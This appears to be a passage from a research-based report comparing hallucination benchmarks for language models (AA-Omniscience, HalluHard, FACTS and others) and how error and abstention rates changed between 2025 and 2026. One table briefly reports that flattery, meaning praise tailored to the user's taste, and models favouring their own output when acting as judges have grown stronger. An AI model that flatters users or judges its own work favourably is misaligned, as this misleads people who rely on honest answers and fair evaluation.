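The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each error, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

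The table combines scores from that paper, the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and the December 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Where a source gives only two of the figures for a model, the others can be calculated from those two, to within rounding error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | | | | | |
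| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| **December 2026** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate is more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had much lower accuracy and declined to answer most questions.

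The lowest hallucination rate in December 2026 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had a net score above 64. A model that answered 65% of the questions correctly and 1% incorrectly would score 64, so Carbon must have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of them. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model that cannot have stored nearly as many facts.

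### Citations, summaries and repeated questions

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests the long, detailed answers that people often want from an assistant, which short questions don't test. It starts conversations from 950 questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judging system then samples up to five claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited documents in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages and functions.

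These were the hallucination rates with and without web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

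The 60% average counts true claims with the wrong citation as errors, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. The questions are also deliberately hard, and half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Fan and colleagues report rates as low as about 1% for the GPT-5 family without search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. Members of the same family had rates of 65% to 85% on HalluHard.

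Mistakes can also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on topics that required citations, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

A different kind of test supplies the facts and checks whether the model sticks to them. Vectara, a software company, has models summarise documents and uses a trained classifier to look for statements that the document doesn't support. A model could do well on this by copying sentences, and a good score says nothing about what it can recall. Google's FACTS benchmark tests answers based on a supplied document alongside answers from memory, from web search and from images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

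| Source of the answer | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 30.6% | 55.8% | 76.4% |
| Web search | 73.2% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Supplied document | 62.1% | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| Images | 39.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks poor at recall here, possibly because it declined to answer many of the questions it missed, given that it had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience around the same time. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 68.8%, and the remaining third or so may also include questions it declined to answer, so Hacks/Hackers may have overstated the error rate in concluding that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

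Averages also don't show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four similar, easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and gave each task to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 attempts at a group right, with four attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single attempts and scored 92.4% on this measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 91.2% of single attempts but scored only 63.0%.

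If Claude's errors had been random, its strict score would have been 0.912¹⁶, or about 23%. The real score is much higher because its failures cluster on particular tasks. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from tasks that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest came from tasks with mixed results. Semantic entropy could miss many of the consistent failures.

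This test covers more than hallucination, and misreading pictures accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. The test includes only tasks that at least one model failed, so its failure rates don't apply to easy tasks in general.

### Errors in the tests

All these tests, except possibly the simplest, use a language model as grader, and graders make mistakes. In HalluHard, two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the automatic judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. That comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers. The judge's 12.1% disagreement with the consensus is much larger than the two-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test, although mistakes in opposite directions may partly cancel out.

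Grading is easier with a short reference answer. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong. About 3% of those might have been correct, according to the review. It did not cover answers marked right, so it doesn't measure how often the grader accepted a false one.

Changing the grader can raise scores even when the tested models have not improved. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its combined index of several tests, and scores rose slightly although the tested models were the same.

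The answer key can be wrong too. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on that test, so faulty questions could account for more than half of its apparent mistakes. That share grows as models improve and make fewer real errors. When Kelly and colleagues checked the 251 groups of tasks that people had found easy enough for *Humanity's First Exam*, they dropped 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

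Models may also have seen the questions in training. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 tasks private. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest secret, so scores on the two sets can be compared. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.991. If leaked answers had helped much, the public scores would have been higher. A model may still have read the questions' source documents, but the test is meant to measure how well models learn facts from documents.

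Testers bias a comparison when they keep questions because certain models failed them. Those models start at a disadvantage, and later models may seem better partly because nobody selected questions that they had failed. Kelly and colleagues chose their tasks using models from before August 2026, while 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after data collection ended. Some of the newer models' lead over the older ones could therefore come from how the tasks were selected.

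### Whether models make fewer errors

The improvement on AA-Omniscience in a year is too large for such problems to explain. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best score was 13. In December 2026, it was 67. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the published figures probably understate the progress. The lowest hallucination rate fell from 17% in April 2026 to 4% in December.

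Older findings about hallucination have therefore become outdated. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each experiment, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

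| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Invented references, miscounted letters, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | False statements on niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models' preference for their own output when they act as judges, uneven "random" numbers, praise that follows the user's taste |

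In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in GPT-3.5's literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did. A verdict of "expired" describes the trend across models, so an effect may still be strong in a particular model. Researchers also tend to publish striking failures, some of which would have looked weaker in any repeat of the experiment.

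Many published error rates are out of date before they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results came out online. More than two-thirds of the 2026 publications tested a model at least a year old.

Newer models do not hallucinate less on every test, however. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds whose facts the researchers control. On the 12 hardest versions of one task, the older o3 had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers picked these versions because at least five models had done badly on them, and the comparison predates the strongest current models. Still, it suggests that errors about information in the prompt can persist while recall of real facts improves.

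### Knowledge, abstention and search

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, correct answers on AA-Omniscience rose from 36% to 79%, wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%, and declined or partial answers fell from 33% to 9%. Since the newer model abstains less, the improvement came from knowledge, either because it stored more facts or because it retrieved them more reliably. We would expect this if errors come from facts that are missing from the model or poorly stored.

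Google's models changed in the opposite way. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 41% of questions and declined or partly answered 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, was wrong on at most about 4%, but its share of correct answers rose by at most about 12 percentage points, so at least two-thirds of the fall in errors must have come from declining or giving partial answers. This supports the view that training and incentives determine how often a model guesses, as does LFM3-1.7B's low rate, because even a model that knows little can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

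A low error rate doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. If Guo and Li are right, a more cautious model should also give fewer correct answers, as the small model did in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Testers could measure the drop by asking Gemini 4 Carbon the same questions twice, once with permission to decline and once without.

Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and research papers, but tended to guess when asked, in the same wording, about real ones with little coverage. A model trained on one obituary of Ida Renshaw may therefore be more likely to give a false birthday for her than for someone whose name was not in its training data. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal.

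Models have no access to search on AA-Omniscience, so search can't explain the trend there, but it greatly reduces errors in practice. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The models are evidently better at finding real papers than at reporting their contents correctly. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files directly from the links they found, so part of the remaining error may come from the search tool.

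Reasoning before answering also helps, though more reasoning doesn't always help more. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. More effort led to longer answers with more references, which gave the model more opportunities to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

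Exaggeration has not declined along with false statements. Queen and Zou found that only three effects had grown stronger over a period in which invented references became rare, and one of them was the tendency to favour certain numbers when asked for random ones. If this general kind of exaggeration caused most hallucinations, the two should have risen or fallen together. Knowledge overshadowing, which is more specific, still occurs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models sometimes gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail. A language model classified 8% of all wrong answers as either this kind of error or acceptance of a false premise. That share could be higher on a test of rare facts, since few of the exam's tasks set a common fact against an obscure one.
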